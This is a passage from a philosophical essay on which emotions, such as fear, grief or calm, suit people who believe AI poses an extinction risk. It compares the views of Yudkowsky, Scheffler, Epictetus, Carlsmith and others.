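Yudkowsky works on his reaction to the danger without changing his estimate of it. He insists that this doesn't involve lying to himself, because he keeps questions of fact separate from the consequences of believing an answer. D'Arms and Jacobson make much the same separation.

As the title suggests, he doubts that many people can copy him. He also accepts that some suffering may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, and that medication may work better than clear thinking when the cause is brain chemistry. One reader added that people whose sense of meaning depends on the world outlasting them may not know what a sane response would be, which is close to what Scheffler predicted. Another reader proposed "Stay still, die quietly" as a plan until a better one came along.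 Someone who puts the risk at 10% can easily find a better plan, since she will probably still need a job and a pension.

The examples of Carlsmith and Yudkowsky show that it is hard to tell from people's moods what they believe. Yudkowsky has spent decades working on the danger. If he had done nothing about it, his calm would be a reason to doubt that he believes in it. People's actions are a better guide to their beliefs, although ordinary citizens have fewer opportunities to act.

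### What each view permits a person to feel

On D'Arms and Jacobson's view, a citizen who thinks the risk is 10% is free to be afraid or not. If she is afraid, hearing that fear is useless isn't enough to talk her out of it. If she would rather be calm, she can think about other things without pretending that AI is safe. Scheffler would let her feel something closer to grief, for people who may never be born and work that may come to nothing.

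Epictetus permits distress only about her own conduct, not about extinction. Paytas would have her aim for the same calm about her own death, but his argument doesn't rule out fear for her children. Kurth would want her to be uneasy as long as she has a decision to make. Carlsmith would let her feel less than her estimate seems to call for, provided she doesn't take the lack of feeling as proof that the estimate is too high. Yudkowsky would allow pain she can't help but discourage her from dramatizing it.

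Barak's advice to live as if things will be OK is compatible with most of this, as long as he offers it as a way to live and not to correct other people's fears. PauseAI can fairly say that fear of extinction is fitting if the danger is as great as it believes. It would need a further argument to show that a calm person who votes, writes and gives money ought to feel afraid as well.
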